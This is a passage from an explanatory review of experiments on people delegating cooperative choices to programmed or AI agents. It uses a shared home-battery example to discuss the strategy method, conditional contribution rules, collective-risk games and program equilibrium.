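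This is the only one of these experiments to report whether people approved of acting through an agent, and disapproval doesn't necessarily mean they disliked the agents' choices. Some participants may have regretted the contribution they chose and no longer endorsed the instruction their agent was following. Others may have liked the contribution but wanted to be able to change it. Some may have found it dull to watch an agent play for ten rounds. Boredom would matter less in the battery example, since hardly anyone wants to make the same decision by hand every evening.

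In the mixed groups, many people also wrongly thought the humans had contributed more than the agents. In groups that missed the target, 80 percent of the 15 people thought so, although the agents had contributed slightly more. In successful groups, 48 percent of the 33 people thought so, although the agents had contributed about 8 percent more. If neighbours have the same bias, they could blame a household for a shortfall because it uses a delegate, even when the delegate gives its full share.

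### What could explain the effect?

De Melo and colleagues have offered several explanations. In 2016, they suggested that people see an agent as a lasting representative of their values and want it to make a good impression. By 2018, they considered this unlikely for their own participants, who were anonymous and met each counterpart at most once. They instead emphasised consistency, arguing that someone who must decide about every possible offer looks for a rule that makes sense across all of them, and that a social norm such as fairness provides one.

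Consistency could explain the results of the experiment in which people filled in the table without an agent. It explains the higher offers made through agents less well, because participants entered one number per game whether they instructed an agent or acted directly, so they had no set of cases to make consistent. Salience can explain both results, since a ticket that might come later is probably less tempting than one available now. But the table experiment doesn't favour salience over consistency, because everyone who filled in the table both decided in advance and considered every case. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing people who decide in advance about a single offer with people who decide in advance about all 21.

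Fernández Domingos and colleagues put more weight on emotions. People hold back because they fear others will let them down, and they react strongly when that happens. An agent could reduce both the fear and the reaction. The refusals in the ultimatum game count against this as a general account. The responder moves last, so nobody can betray them afterwards, but the effect still appears. If agents made people less vengeful, participants should also have accepted more unfair offers through an agent, but they accepted fewer. The 2019 result held against both cooperative and competitive players, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that programming an agent helps mainly by calming fear of competitive players. Fear could still matter in the collective-risk game, where contributors depend on each other, but the study did not vary fear separately.

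Researchers also describe delegation as a commitment device, which keeps people to a cooperative plan. The best test of this is the 2019 experiment in which participants could change their minds, and the effect persisted there. Commitment could still play a part, because many people leave a setting alone once they have entered it. They may stick to a policy they can change almost as closely as to one they can't. A clearer test would ask people to confirm or replace their choice in every round.

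### When people build tougher agents

The evidence that people cooperate less through an agent comes mainly from research on peer-designed agents, which De Melo and colleagues review. People program these agents to act for them so that researchers can use the agents in place of human participants. Barbara Grosz, Sarit Kraus and Shavit Talman (2004) found that people negotiating in the game Colored Trails were more demanding through an agent than in person. Avshalom Elmalech, David Sarne and Noa Agmon (2014) found that people who had programmed an agent made decisions closer to those of game-theoretic models. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite Efrat Manistersky for a similar result, and point out that in negotiation or trading, being closer to those models means being more selfish.

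Other studies found little difference. In economic exchanges and parking simulations, some researchers found that people and their programs behaved the same way. In a game of trust and revenge, Azaria, Richardson and Rosenfeld reported that people trusted as much through agents as in person but took slightly more revenge.

De Melo and colleagues suggested in 2016 that tough negotiators might also be showing a concern for fairness, because they refuse to accept less than they deserve. Their own negotiation experiment can't settle this, since the buyer's offers were always poor and a fair-minded seller and a greedy one would both have held out. A better test would include a buyer who opens with an even split. A seller who cares about fairness should accept that offer, while one who just wants more should keep bargaining.

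Alternatively, people may think harder when they write a program and so get better at whatever the game rewards. Elmalech and colleagues found that programming improved people's problem-solving. This could make them more selfish in a negotiation and more cooperative in the collective-risk game, where losing everything is much worse than contributing one's share. It would also fit an experiment on human delegates by Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani, in which delegation raised contributions towards a joint target. The explanation works less well for the air-conditioning dilemma, where a player who thinks only of the immediate payoff turns the cooling on, and for ordinary evenings in the battery example.

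People who delegate to other people often become less generous. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found that participants tended to choose agents who would give away the least, and used them to deflect responsibility. In the experiments on offers and refusals, participants couldn't easily blame the agent for a low offer, because they had specified exactly what it would do (for example, "offer 2").

### Agents that interpret their instructions

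A language model can leave people room to deny that they asked for a selfish choice. If a household writes "keep our costs down" and its agent contributes nothing, the household can tell itself that it never asked for that. The die-rolling study by Köbis and colleagues is consistent with this, since people asked for more cheating through goals than through explicit rules. The results on fairness through programmed agents may therefore not apply to agents that interpret what people write. In 2026, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* still listed whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative as an open question, and proposed experiments in which people and agents interact repeatedly.

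People generally cooperate less with machines than with other people, a gap known as the machine penalty. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that agents based on language models could close the gap by acting fairly, but not by acting selfishly or altruistically. If this holds for agents acting on someone's behalf, a household that tells its agent to give whatever the neighbours need may get less cooperation than one that tells it to do its fair share.

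Cooperation may also depend on how much of the decision the machine takes over. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied pairs of people coordinating robot cars that faced each other, with help from automatic braking or steering. According to Sony CSL, Kasahara's laboratory, the two kinds of help affected coordination differently, apparently because one supports the driver's own decision and the other replaces it. People's informal norms of taking turns and returning favours could break down when a machine that doesn't follow them takes over the decision.

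## Does deciding in advance change the choice, even without an agent?

De Melo and colleagues found that people who answered in advance refused more unfair offers even when they had no agent. If that holds more widely, taking instructions in advance changes what people ask for, regardless of what the delegate then does. Economists have studied for decades whether people choose the same way in advance as they do in the moment, because many of their experiments collect answers in advance.

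### One dilemma, two ways of asking

Suppose two of the households, one upstairs and one downstairs, share a smaller reserve. Each unit they release still saves 1.6, but the two households now split the saving, so each gets 0.8. The upstairs household decides whether to release all of its 20 units or none, and then the downstairs household faces the same choice.

| | Downstairs gives | Downstairs keeps |
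|---|---|---|
| Upstairs gives | 32 each | Upstairs 16, downstairs 36 |
| Upstairs keeps | Upstairs 36, downstairs 16 | 20 each |

Downstairs gets 4 more by keeping its units, whatever upstairs does, but both do better if both give than if both keep. This is a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a two-party social dilemma in which one side moves first.

Under the direct-response method, the downstairs household sees what the upstairs household did and then decides. Under the strategy method, it says beforehand what it will do if upstairs gives and if upstairs keeps, and only the answer that matches what upstairs did takes effect. A conditional rule in a delegate's settings works the same way.

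Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, explain why the strategy method appeals to researchers. In one game, first movers could settle the outcome themselves or leave it to a partner, and only five of 66 left it to the partner. Direct responses would have produced five observations of partners' choices, but asking every partner in advance what they would do produced 66. In Reinhard Selten's original version (1967), participants played the game directly until they understood it, then wrote a complete strategy, which they could later revise. Most researchers now ask only what participants would do in each situation.

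### Why the answers should match

Standard game theory predicts the same choices under both methods. Suppose downstairs thinks upstairs will give with probability $p$. Let $u_G$ be how much downstairs values the result of its answer if upstairs gives, and $u_K$ the same if upstairs keeps. The two answers together are worth

$$p\,u_G + (1-p)\,u_K.$$

The first answer affects only $u_G$ and the second only $u_K$, so the household's best answer for each case is what it would choose if it knew that case was real. The probability changes how much each answer matters but not which answer is best. The only exception is a case the household considers impossible, for which every answer is equally good.

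This argument works for unselfish people too. If downstairs values returning a favour at 6, then giving after upstairs has given is worth 38 to it and keeping is worth 36, so it will give whether it decides that evening or a month ahead.

### Where the argument can fail

The formula assumes that how people feel about one case doesn't depend on what they entered for the other. Chen and Schonger argue in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method I* that researchers often overlook this assumption. The two methods are equivalent in terms of money, but people also care about things like self-image and duty, which can depend on the whole set of answers.

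Their example is an ultimatum game in which one person divides 50 units and can offer the other either 10 or 25. Suppose the responder likes to think of himself as someone who doesn't accept an insulting offer, and that this feeling is worth 5 to him. If he receives an offer of 10, he accepts it, because 10 is more than 5. If he has to answer in advance and thinks there is a 20 percent chance of the low offer, refusing it loses him only 2 on average, and he has the good feeling whichever offer comes, so he enters a refusal. In general, he will refuse in advance whenever his average loss is less than the feeling is worth, which here means whenever the chance of a low offer is below 50 percent.

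The same thing could make a household's policy too generous. Suppose downstairs would enjoy being a household that gives even to a neighbour who keeps everything, and values this at 2. It would lose 4 by giving to such a neighbour, so on the evening itself it would keep its units. If it thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that upstairs will keep, its average loss from entering "give anyway" in advance is 0.8. That is less than the 2 it gains, so it will probably enter "give anyway".

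Other explanations don't depend on such a calculation. Someone may be angry at a selfish neighbour but only mildly disapprove of a hypothetical one. People may also put less effort into each answer because most never take effect; in a table with 21 rows, only one counts. Or they may think harder, because the form makes them consider cases they would otherwise have ignored.

Seeing the cases side by side can also suggest a different standard of behaviour. In *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, Columbus and Böhm (2021) gave 1,088 people in Germany €10 each and let them transfer any part of it to a partner, who would receive double. Participants first said what they expected their partner to transfer and chose their own transfer. They then filled in what they would transfer for each amount the partner might send. On average, they transferred €5.94 in the first choice, but only €4.72 in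 their answer for the amount they had expected from their partner. The gap among conditional cooperators came from those who expected little from their partner.

A second study suggested why. People thought equal sharing was more appropriate when they made a single choice, but thought matching the partner was more appropriate when they saw all the cases. This is indirect evidence about the direct-response method, because the people who made a single choice had to guess what their partner would do.

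How people are asked to choose can matter more than when they choose. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied games in which two players alternate, and each can either take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass. The same people played six such games in three ways. They chose turn by turn, said in advance what they would do at every turn, or named in advance only the turn at which they would take the money. They let the game run longer when they named a single turn. Choosing turn by turn and stating a choice for every turn in advance gave detectably different results in only one of the six games.

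Hu and colleagues explain this by the number of options. Suppose a careless player with three turns picks at random. He takes the money at his first turn half the time if he is asked to take or pass, but only a quarter of the time if he is asked to choose between "first turn", "second turn", "third turn" and "never". A player who expects some partners to be careless therefore has more reason to keep passing when partners choose from the longer list. A delegate's settings could have a similar effect. A household might be more patient with a free-rider if it picks a number of evenings from a menu than if it ticks "continue" or "stop" for each evening.

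### What 29 comparisons found

Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found one, and nine had mixed results. Several of the comparisons used prisoner's dilemmas like the one between the two households. In Brandts and Charness's own earlier experiment, neither first movers nor responders behaved detectably differently, and in a repeated version by Reuben and Suetens, cooperation was almost identical between the methods. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) also found no significant difference (p = 0.236).

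Counting studies this way gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one. One of the mixed results comes from a trust game with 19 responders per method. Eight cooperated when they responded directly, and five did when they answered in advance. That gap would matter a great deal if it were real, but 19 people per method are too few to tell whether it is.

Brandts and Charness also looked for features that predicted a gap. Whether a game involved emotions made no clear difference overall. All four studies that found a gap asked for at most two conditional answers, and three of the four involved a game that people played only once. The clearest pattern was that people punished more, including by refusing unfair offers, when they responded directly. All five studies that measured punishment found this.

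| What responders did | Answering in advance | Responding directly |
|---|---|---|
| Punished a selfish choice, at low cost to themselves | 0% | 42% |
| Punished an unfavourable choice after a deceptive message | 28% | 56% |
| Punished an unfavourable choice after an honest message | 12% | 27% |
| Refused an unequal offer in a small ultimatum game | 30% | 44% |

In another of the five studies, cooperators punished defectors almost twice as much when they responded directly. If the method made no difference, all five would find more punishment with direct responses only one time in 32. But the studies differ in many ways, and a reviewer of the survey pointed out that some of the patterns could be coincidences. The gap in the table's first row also disappeared when punishment became expensive, perhaps because hardly anyone punished under either method.

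### Some experiments find the opposite

Chen and Schonger (2025), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, found that people were more forgiving when they responded directly than when they decided in advance. In an online ultimatum game, 78 responders accepted about 92 percent of offers when responding directly and 71 percent when deciding in advance. In a laboratory experiment in Magdeburg with 418 participants, responders were 18 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer when responding directly. The gap grew to 27 points when the instructions called the two players "dictator" and "subject" instead of "proposer" and "respondent", though the evidence for this increase is weaker. In a prisoner's dilemma with three players, people who responded directly were also less willing to punish those who hadn't cooperated.

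These results agree with those of de Melo and colleagues but conflict with the survey's five studies. Both sets of results could be right if anger makes people harsher when someone has just treated them badly, and wanting to be someone who stands up for themselves makes people harsher when they will probably never lose anything by their policy. Which effect is stronger could then depend on how provoking the act is, how likely people think it is, and how much they would lose by retaliating. No experiment has yet varied all three to test this.

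In one experiment in the survey, people sometimes acted more leniently than the strategy they had submitted. Participants could adopt a recommended strategy of cooperating until someone defects, then never cooperating again. With the recommendation, eight of 30 choices differed from the submitted strategy, compared with three of 31 without it. Typically, the person had adopted the recommended strategy but cooperated when it required defection.

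### The same people under both methods

Most of these studies compare different groups of people, so equal averages could hide individuals who changed their minds in opposite directions. In *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012) had the same people both decide in advance and respond directly. Those whose advance answers identified them as conditional cooperators also cooperated conditionally when they responded directly, and those identified as free-riders contributed less than everyone else. An earlier experiment by Fischbacher and Gächter, which Brandts and Charness include, found that most people contributed within 2 units of what their own table predicted in at least seven of ten rounds.

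The amounts match less well than the types. According to Columbus and Böhm, the 2012 experiment also found that conditional cooperators contributed more without a table than their tables predicted, given what they expected from others. A manufacturer could therefore rely on advance answers to learn whether a household wants to match its neighbours, but should be more careful about using them to set the exact number of units.

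Other experiments let people revise a plan once they knew which case was real, and few did. In a trust game, 12 of 80 responders changed their planned answer, six to return more and six to return less, although changing it cost them a little money. In an experiment on insurance, two of 63 people changed their plan. Brandts and Charness note that this could mean that people choose the same way in advance as on the spot, or that they dislike changing their minds. A household that leaves its AI agent's rule unchanged has therefore not necessarily confirmed it.

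### Over 8,000 participants and two simple games

Roel and Chen (2026; a different Chen) ran a much larger comparison in *Strategy vs. direct-response method*, with over 8,000 participants on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. The experiment used a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game. Some second movers responded directly and others answered in advance. To vary participants' expectations, the researchers also told some that first movers in earlier experiments had mostly been selfish, and told others that most had not.

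Answering in advance made people less likely to reward defection or refuse fair offers. It did not appear to change how readily they rewarded cooperation or refused unfair offers. Roel and Chen interpret this pattern as a reduction in mistakes. In the battery example, downstairs would be less likely to give when upstairs keeps everything, but as likely as before to give when upstairs gives.

Slips could produce this pattern. Suppose half of all people want to reward cooperation and 4 percent want to reward defection. If one person in ten doesn't read the screen and picks at random, the share rewarding cooperation stays at 50 percent, but the share rewarding defection rises to 8.6 percent. Random answers add most to choices that few people want. If people read more carefully when they see both cases, the extra rewards for defection will disappear and the rewards for cooperation will hardly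 change.

This explanation is convincing for fair offers. Someone who refuses an even split leaves both sides with nothing and has no unfairness to protest against, so most such refusals probably are slips. It is less convincing for rewarding defection, because some people may want to be generous whatever the other person does. A household could decide to do its share regardless of what others do. But if it is asked side by side what to do when others cooperate and when they defect, giving the same answer twice may look naive, and it may change its answer about defection. Columbus and Böhm's results fit this reading, because seeing all the cases made people think of matching rather than sharing equally.

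In *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*, Chen and Roel (2019) had registered two other explanations for differences between the methods before the experiment. One was that people have trouble considering each case separately, so someone who expects selfishness also answers the cooperative case less kindly. The other was that when selfish people consider a case unlikely, they use their answer to show that they repay kindness and punish selfishness, because it will probably cost them nothing. Either could make an advance answer misleading even if everyone read the screen correctly.

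To tell mistakes from deliberate generosity, researchers could show people who rewarded a defector their answer and ask whether they meant it. Most people who made a mistake should change their answer, while most who were being generous should keep it. But if the screen also shows the cooperative case, people can again compare the two cases, and that comparison may have changed their original answer.

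### What a delegate should expect

A household's advance instructions about ordinary giving and keeping will probably be close to what it would choose each evening. Most of the prisoner's dilemma evidence supports this, as does research that tested the same people under both methods. Where they differ, the advance instructions may contain fewer mistakes, but they may also leave out some generosity that the household would not have regretted.

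Instructions about retaliation are less reliable. If the downstairs household stops sharing with a neighbour who keeps everything, it also saves 4, so anger and self-interest favour the same choice and the two methods may well give the same result. A gap is more likely if the delegate can hurt the neighbour in a way that also hurts its own household, for example by refusing to swap time slots when the swap would help both. A household that didn't ask for this in advance might want it once someone has deceived it. Another might write "never deal with them again" and relent after a week. The evidence doesn't show which is more common, so a developer can't correct for the gap by making every advance rule a little harsher or milder.

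Selten's original procedure suggests that a household could improve its policy by first running its battery by hand for a few weeks, so that it has met at least some of the cases the policy covers. Chen and Schonger recommend that researchers run a pilot to check whether the two methods agree before they rely on advance answers. A manufacturer could do the same by asking some test households for a rule and others for a decision on the evening itself, then comparing the answers case by case. It would need many households to learn about responses to provocation, because provocations don't occur on most evenings.

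## How well do conditional rules carry out what people meant?

A household's rule can lead to a result the household didn't want, even if it matches what the household would choose on any single evening, because the neighbours' delegates react to one another. A household that fills in its settings one case at a time doesn't see what all four sets of rules will do together over a month.

### What people put in the table

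The 21-row table that Fischbacher and colleagues used would almost work as a settings page. Every evening the delegate would look up the previous evening's average and give the amount entered beside it. The experiment had the same payoffs as the battery example, and participants had a reason to fill in the table carefully, because the roll of a die selected one member of each group whose table counted for real money. The 44 students produced these patterns:

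| Pattern in the table | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Give more when the others give more | 22 | 50% |
| Give nothing in any row | 13 | 30% |
| Roughly match the others up to 10, then give less as they give more | 6 | 14% |
| Something else | 3 | 7% |

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most of the rest set their answers a little lower, so a typical rule was roughly "I'll do nearly as much as you do". Just 11.9 percent of all the conditional cooperators' entries were above the average they were responding to.

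Later experiments found similar types in much larger samples. In the study by Fischbacher and Gächter, 55 percent were conditional cooperators. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, found that the mix of types barely changed across groups of 3, 9 and 30 and different returns on contributions, in two studies with 936 and 1,200 participants. A weakness of the original method is that a person's table has only a one in 30 chance of counting in a group of 30. They also tested a version in which the table counts half the time, and people filled it in much the same way.

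A delegate that follows such a table still differs from the person who wrote it. Gächter and Marino Fages could predict each person's contribution from that person's table and what they expected the others to give. The delegate has no expectations, so it applies the table to yesterday's average. A household that knows a neighbour is away for the weekend can disregard that neighbour's low contribution, but its delegate can't.

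The wording of the page may matter too. Gächter and Marino Fages review earlier studies that found more conditional cooperators and fewer free-riders when people had to build up a common resource than when they had to maintain an existing one. Users might therefore fill in the table differently if the question is how much to release into the reserve rather than how much to leave there.

### What the rules do together

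Suppose all four households give 20 units on the first evening, and each delegate then gives 2 units less than the others' average on the previous evening. Everyone gives 18 on the second evening, 16 on the third, and nothing on the eleventh, by which time each household's payoff has fallen from 32 to 20. In the table, this rule looks nearly cooperative because it gives 18 when the others give 20.

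Even one delegate with this rule can steadily reduce the building's total. If all four delegates match the others' average exactly, the total never changes, because each household's contribution counts for a third in each of its three neighbours' averages. Each delegate that gives 2 less than that average lowers the total by 2 units every evening. A total of 80 lasts ten evenings with four such delegates and is almost gone after 40 evenings with one such delegate and three exact matchers, assuming that delegates can give fractions of a unit. No household would stand out in the log as the culprit, since the one responsible is never more than 2 units below its neighbours.

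Fischbacher and colleagues suggested that something like this explains why contributions decline in almost all repeated public goods experiments. Their explanation assumes that people's tables stay the same as they gain experience. A delegate's table does stay the same until someone edits its settings.

Other combinations settle at a positive level. Suppose two delegates match the others' average, one always gives 20 and one always gives 0. If the matchers both give $m$, each of them sees an average of $(20 + 0 + m)/3$, so they stop changing when

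$$m = \frac{20 + 0 + m}{3}, \quad\text{which gives } m = 10.$$

The matchers end up giving 10 each, whatever they gave at first. If they start at 20, they go to 13.3, then 11.1, then 10.4. Once they have settled, each matcher gets 26, the household that always gives gets 16, and the free-rider gets 36.

| Rules of the four delegates | Contributions they settle at | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| All match, having opened with 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 32 each |
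| All give 2 less than the others' average | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20 each |
| Two match, one always gives 20, one always gives 0 | 10, 10, 20, 0 | 26, 26, 16, 36 |
| Two give 2 less, one always gives 20, one always gives 0 | 7, 7, 20, 0 | 26.6, 26.6, 13.6, 33.6 |

Whether the matching households meant to give 10 depends on why they wanted to match. A household that didn't want to give more than a typical neighbour may be content with 10. One that meant "I'll do my full share as long as most people do theirs" probably had 20 or 0 in mind and never imagined averaging one neighbour who gives everything with one who gives nothing.

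The hump-shaped pattern can go wrong even faster. In a simplified version, a delegate matches the others' average up to 10 and gives 20 minus that average when it is higher. If four such delegates all start by giving 20, they give 0 on the second evening and every evening after that, though they would have stayed at 10 if they had started there. Someone who gives less when the others are already giving plenty probably doesn't expect them to cut back at the same time.

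### Missing a target by a few units

The largest test of conditional rules in a collective-risk dilemma is by Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*. They recruited 460 people online and put them into 115 groups of four. Each person started with 40 units, and each group had ten rounds to collect 80. If a group fell short, its members had a 50 percent chance of losing everything they had kept. At that risk, if nobody gives anything, each member ends up with 20 units on average, the same as if all four had given 20 to reach the target, so a group that misses the target may have decided not to try.

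In 44 groups, people made every contribution themselves. In the other 71, each person programmed an agent before the game and couldn't change it during play. They chose an opening contribution, two sets of responses to each possible average of the others' last contributions, and the amount in the common account at which the agent would switch from the first set to the second. People in some groups could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round, which meant eight entries per agent. In the others they could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, which meant twelve. After the game, all the groups unexpectedly played it again with the same members, and those with agents could reprogram them first.

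With three levels, groups with agents contributed significantly more in both games than groups whose members played for themselves. They collected an average of 91.78 units in the first game and 79.85 in the second, but were not detectably more likely to reach the target. With five levels, both kinds of group contributed similar amounts, but only about half of the groups with agents reached the target, compared with 91 percent of the groups without them.

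Terrucha and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of precision. The groups with agents collected close to the target of 80 on average, but their totals varied widely. If one group collects 100 and another 60, their average is exactly 80, but the first group has wasted 20 units and the second may lose everything.

Small differences between rules can have large consequences. Suppose four agents with five contribution levels all match the others' average, rounded to the nearest whole number. Three open with 2 and one opens with 1. The group collects 7 units in the first round and 8 in each of the other nine, finishing with 79, one unit short of its target. All four members then have a 50 percent chance of losing what they kept. A person would see 71 in the account before the last round and could easily contribute an extra unit. An agent could do this only if its owner had foreseen the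 shortfall and set the switching point accordingly, and the settings had no entry for the number of rounds left.

People who played for themselves used this flexibility. Many gave more than 2 units a round early on and less later, which few agents did. Agents were more likely to give a high amount throughout. Contributions within a group were also much more unequal when agents made them, whatever the number of levels.

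This inequality arose even though very few people wrote a fixed rule. Only 16 of the 284 people with agents entered the same number for every case in both sets of responses, yet most agents gave roughly the same amount every round. Conditional rules can produce this pattern. Suppose one agent gives 4 whenever the others average 1, and the other three give one unit less than the average they see. If they open with 4, 1, 1 and 1, the three see an average of 2 and keep giving 1, while the generous agent sees an average of 1 and keeps giving 4. After ten rounds, the generous agent's owner has nothing left, the other three owners have 30 units each, and the group is still 10 short. The generous person might have meant to help out for only a round or two.

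### Trying again after a failure

People whose agents had been in an unsuccessful group in the first game increased their contributions in the second much more than people whose agents had been in a successful one. Among groups that played for themselves, however, those that had failed the first game collected less in the second than those that had succeeded, and were more likely to fail again.

Terrucha and colleagues offer several possible reasons. People who programme an agent may decide more calmly, treat a low contribution as a programming mistake instead of a betrayal, or care more about the target than about punishing anyone. Between games, everyone saw what each member had earned, but people with agents also saw how the other agents were programmed, so they could discover that an agent that gave little would have given more in a different group. The researchers think this might make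 people more forgiving, but they would need to test a version in which the rules stay hidden to find out.

Other research suggests that seeing the rules could matter. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants tried to infer strategies from sequences of moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When several strategies fitted the moves equally well, participants tended to infer one that punishes. Neighbours who can read only the battery's log, not its rule, might likewise infer deliberate retaliation when the rule is to give a little less than average.

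The contrast is based partly on very few groups, since only seven groups that played for themselves failed the first game, compared with 29 groups with agents. Some of the increase after failure could also be regression to the mean. A group that fails has usually collected less than most groups, so even fairly arbitrary reprogramming would tend to raise its total.

With three levels, revision brought the average total for groups with agents from nearly 12 units above the target to almost exactly the target, but the groups didn't become detectably more successful. Suppose a group of four collects 92 units, 12 more than it needs. If each member notices the excess and reprograms their agent to give 12 less, the total falls by 48, to 44. They needed to cut only 3 units each, but each member would have to know that the others were cutting too.

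These failures are therefore weak evidence of what the members wanted. Most people with agents appear to have aimed for the target and missed. Some groups without agents, especially those with three contribution levels, seem to have stopped trying to reach it in the second game. That is a reasonable choice when the risk is 50 percent.

### Writing a whole strategy

Two households that share a reserve night after night are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and economists have asked people to write complete strategies for this game. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) found that three simple strategies accounted for most choices. Always Defect never shares. Tit-for-Tat starts by sharing and then copies what the other side did last time. Grim shares until the other side fails to, and then never shares again. How often people chose each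 one varied systematically with the payoffs and with how likely the game was to continue.

People don't necessarily start with simple rules. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let participants write rules that involve chance, such as sharing with a certain probability, and a majority did. Over time, their strategies became less random and moved towards three simple ones.

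In an earlier experiment, reported in *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Romero and Rosokha (2017) gave students at Purdue University a tool for writing "if this, then that" rules with almost complete freedom. Each rule specifies a sequence of past moves by both players and the move to play next. If several rules fit, the one with the longest sequence applies. The students first played by hand, then wrote rules while playing, and finally watched their rules, which they could no longer change, play 30 games. Each of these games had a 95 percent chance of continuing after every round.

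The tool was demanding, and the researchers excluded 34 of the 116 students from their analysis, nearly all because they scored below 18 out of 20 on a quiz about how it worked. The other 82 had written about 11 rules each when their rules were locked. Around 60 percent of their rule sets didn't exactly match any of 20 well-known strategies, but about three quarters behaved much like Tit-for-Tat, Grim, Always Defect or a version of Tit-for-Tat that starts by defecting.

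The remaining differences mattered. At some point, 40 of the 82 students had a rule that told them to defect after several rounds in which both sides had cooperated, and 33 used one. Such a rule can go unused for most of a game and then end cooperation permanently. Romero and Rosokha think these rules may be a way to test whether the other side can be exploited.

In the example of the two households from the smaller reserve, each gets 32 an evening if both share and 20 if neither does, and a household that keeps its units while the other shares gets 36. Suppose both delegates follow Grim, but upstairs has added a rule to hold back once after four good evenings. Upstairs gains 4 on the fifth evening, but neither delegate shares after that, so upstairs loses 12 every evening from then on. If both used Tit-for-Tat and one of them held back once, they would take turns sharing, and each would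 average 26 an evening instead of 32.

Romero and Rosokha simulated games between all the students' rule sets to measure the effect of longer rules. With every rule included, cooperation fell from 69 percent in the first four rounds to 54 percent in the last four. When they deleted every rule that looked back more than one round, it fell only to 66 percent. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that standard statistical methods for inferring strategies from play recover them fairly well, but Romero and Rosokha found that these methods can miss the longer rules, which are rarely used. A delegate that learns a household's policy from its past choices could therefore miss the rule that eventually ends cooperation, because that rule may hardly appear in the log.

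The students' behaviour after the locked stage suggests that their rules no longer matched what they wanted. In one of the two versions of the experiment, they went back to playing by hand. Their rules had cooperated 56 percent of the time in the last 20 automated games, but the students then cooperated 76 percent of the time. One of the three sessions ran out of time before the return to manual play, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same people, but the gap is large. Romero and Rosokha suggest that the students had kept learning while they watched their rules play.

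### Could a better settings page help?

A manufacturer might begin by asking users for fewer numbers, though the evidence for this is indirect. In Terrucha and colleagues' experiment, groups with agents seemed to succeed more often with eight entries than with twelve, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the shorter form also restricted what the agents could contribute. In Romero and Rosokha's simulation, deleting longer rules led to more cooperation, but nobody asked the students whether they would have agreed to the deletion, and testing a partner now and then is a legitimate policy, even if an unfriendly one.

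Short menus also leave out rules that some people want. A page offering only "match the others" and "give nothing" would exactly reproduce the tables of only 17 of Fischbacher and colleagues' 44 participants. Some extra settings are worth adding. If each of the four households adds "but never less than 10" to its rule of giving 2 less than the others, contributions stop falling at 10 and each household gets 26 instead of 20. For a building with a storm target, the most useful extra setting might be "if we're still short on the last evening, add up to 5 units". None of these experiments tested either kind of safeguard.

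A simulated preview would let the household see the consequences of its rule before it takes effect. Romero and Rosokha's tool had a simple version that showed students which rule was about to apply and what move it would make. They could then edit the rule or override the move. By the last practice game they overrode only 2 percent of moves, so their rules had come to closely match their round-by-round choices. But there was no group without the preview, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped. A preview of only the next move also wouldn't reveal a slow decline.

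A preview of a whole month has to assume how the neighbours will behave, and the designer would probably choose that assumption. For the household that gives 2 less than the others' average, a preview that assumes the other three always give 20 will show a steady contribution of 18 and a payoff of 33.2 an evening, which looks excellent. If it assumes that they use the same rule, it will show everyone giving nothing within two weeks. A fair preview would show both cases, and perhaps a third with one free-rider. Researchers could test it by giving half the households the preview and asking all of them a month later whether the delegate had done what they meant.

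Scheduled revision has the most direct evidence. Terrucha and colleagues' participants moved closer to the target when they could reprogram their agents, and Romero and Rosokha's students behaved differently after seeing their rules in action. Neither experiment compared people who could revise their rules with people who had to keep them, and neither tested how often a delegate should ask. An early review, after a week or two, would catch the household whose "nearly matching" rule has already halved the building's reserve. Staggering the reviews might also help, so that the four households don't all correct the same shortfall at once. However, frequent changes could make a policy less useful to neighbours who rely on it.

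## Is a standing policy a wish or a strategic commitment?

Neighbours who can see a household's policy may change their behaviour in response. The household then has a reason to choose a policy for its effect on them, even if it would act differently with nobody watching. For example, a household might adopt the policy "If you hold back once, we'll never share with you again" even though it would forgive a lapse within a day and hopes never to use the rule.

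### Two selfish households that share

Suppose the upstairs and downstairs households use their smaller reserve for one last evening before both move out, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Each household scores the result in points and cares only about its own score.

| | Downstairs shares | Downstairs holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Upstairs shares | 3 each | Upstairs 0, downstairs 5 |
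| Upstairs holds back | Upstairs 5, downstairs 0 | 1 each |

As before, a household gets more points by holding back, whatever the other household does. If neither delegate can see the other's policy, both households will choose "always hold back" and get 1 point each.

The result can change if the delegates can read each other's instructions before they act. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose both households submit the same program, which shares if the other program is identical to it and otherwise holds back. The programs match, so both delegates share and each household gets 3. If upstairs submits any other program, the downstairs delegate holds back and upstairs gets at most 1. The same is true for downstairs, so neither household can gain by switching programs,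 even though neither cares about the other.

Visible policies make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. If downstairs submits "always hold back", upstairs can do no better than hold back too, so the households can also get stuck at 1 point each. The comparison is also so literal that two programs that always act alike but differ by a comma don't match. Delegates from different manufacturers might therefore never cooperate under this rule.

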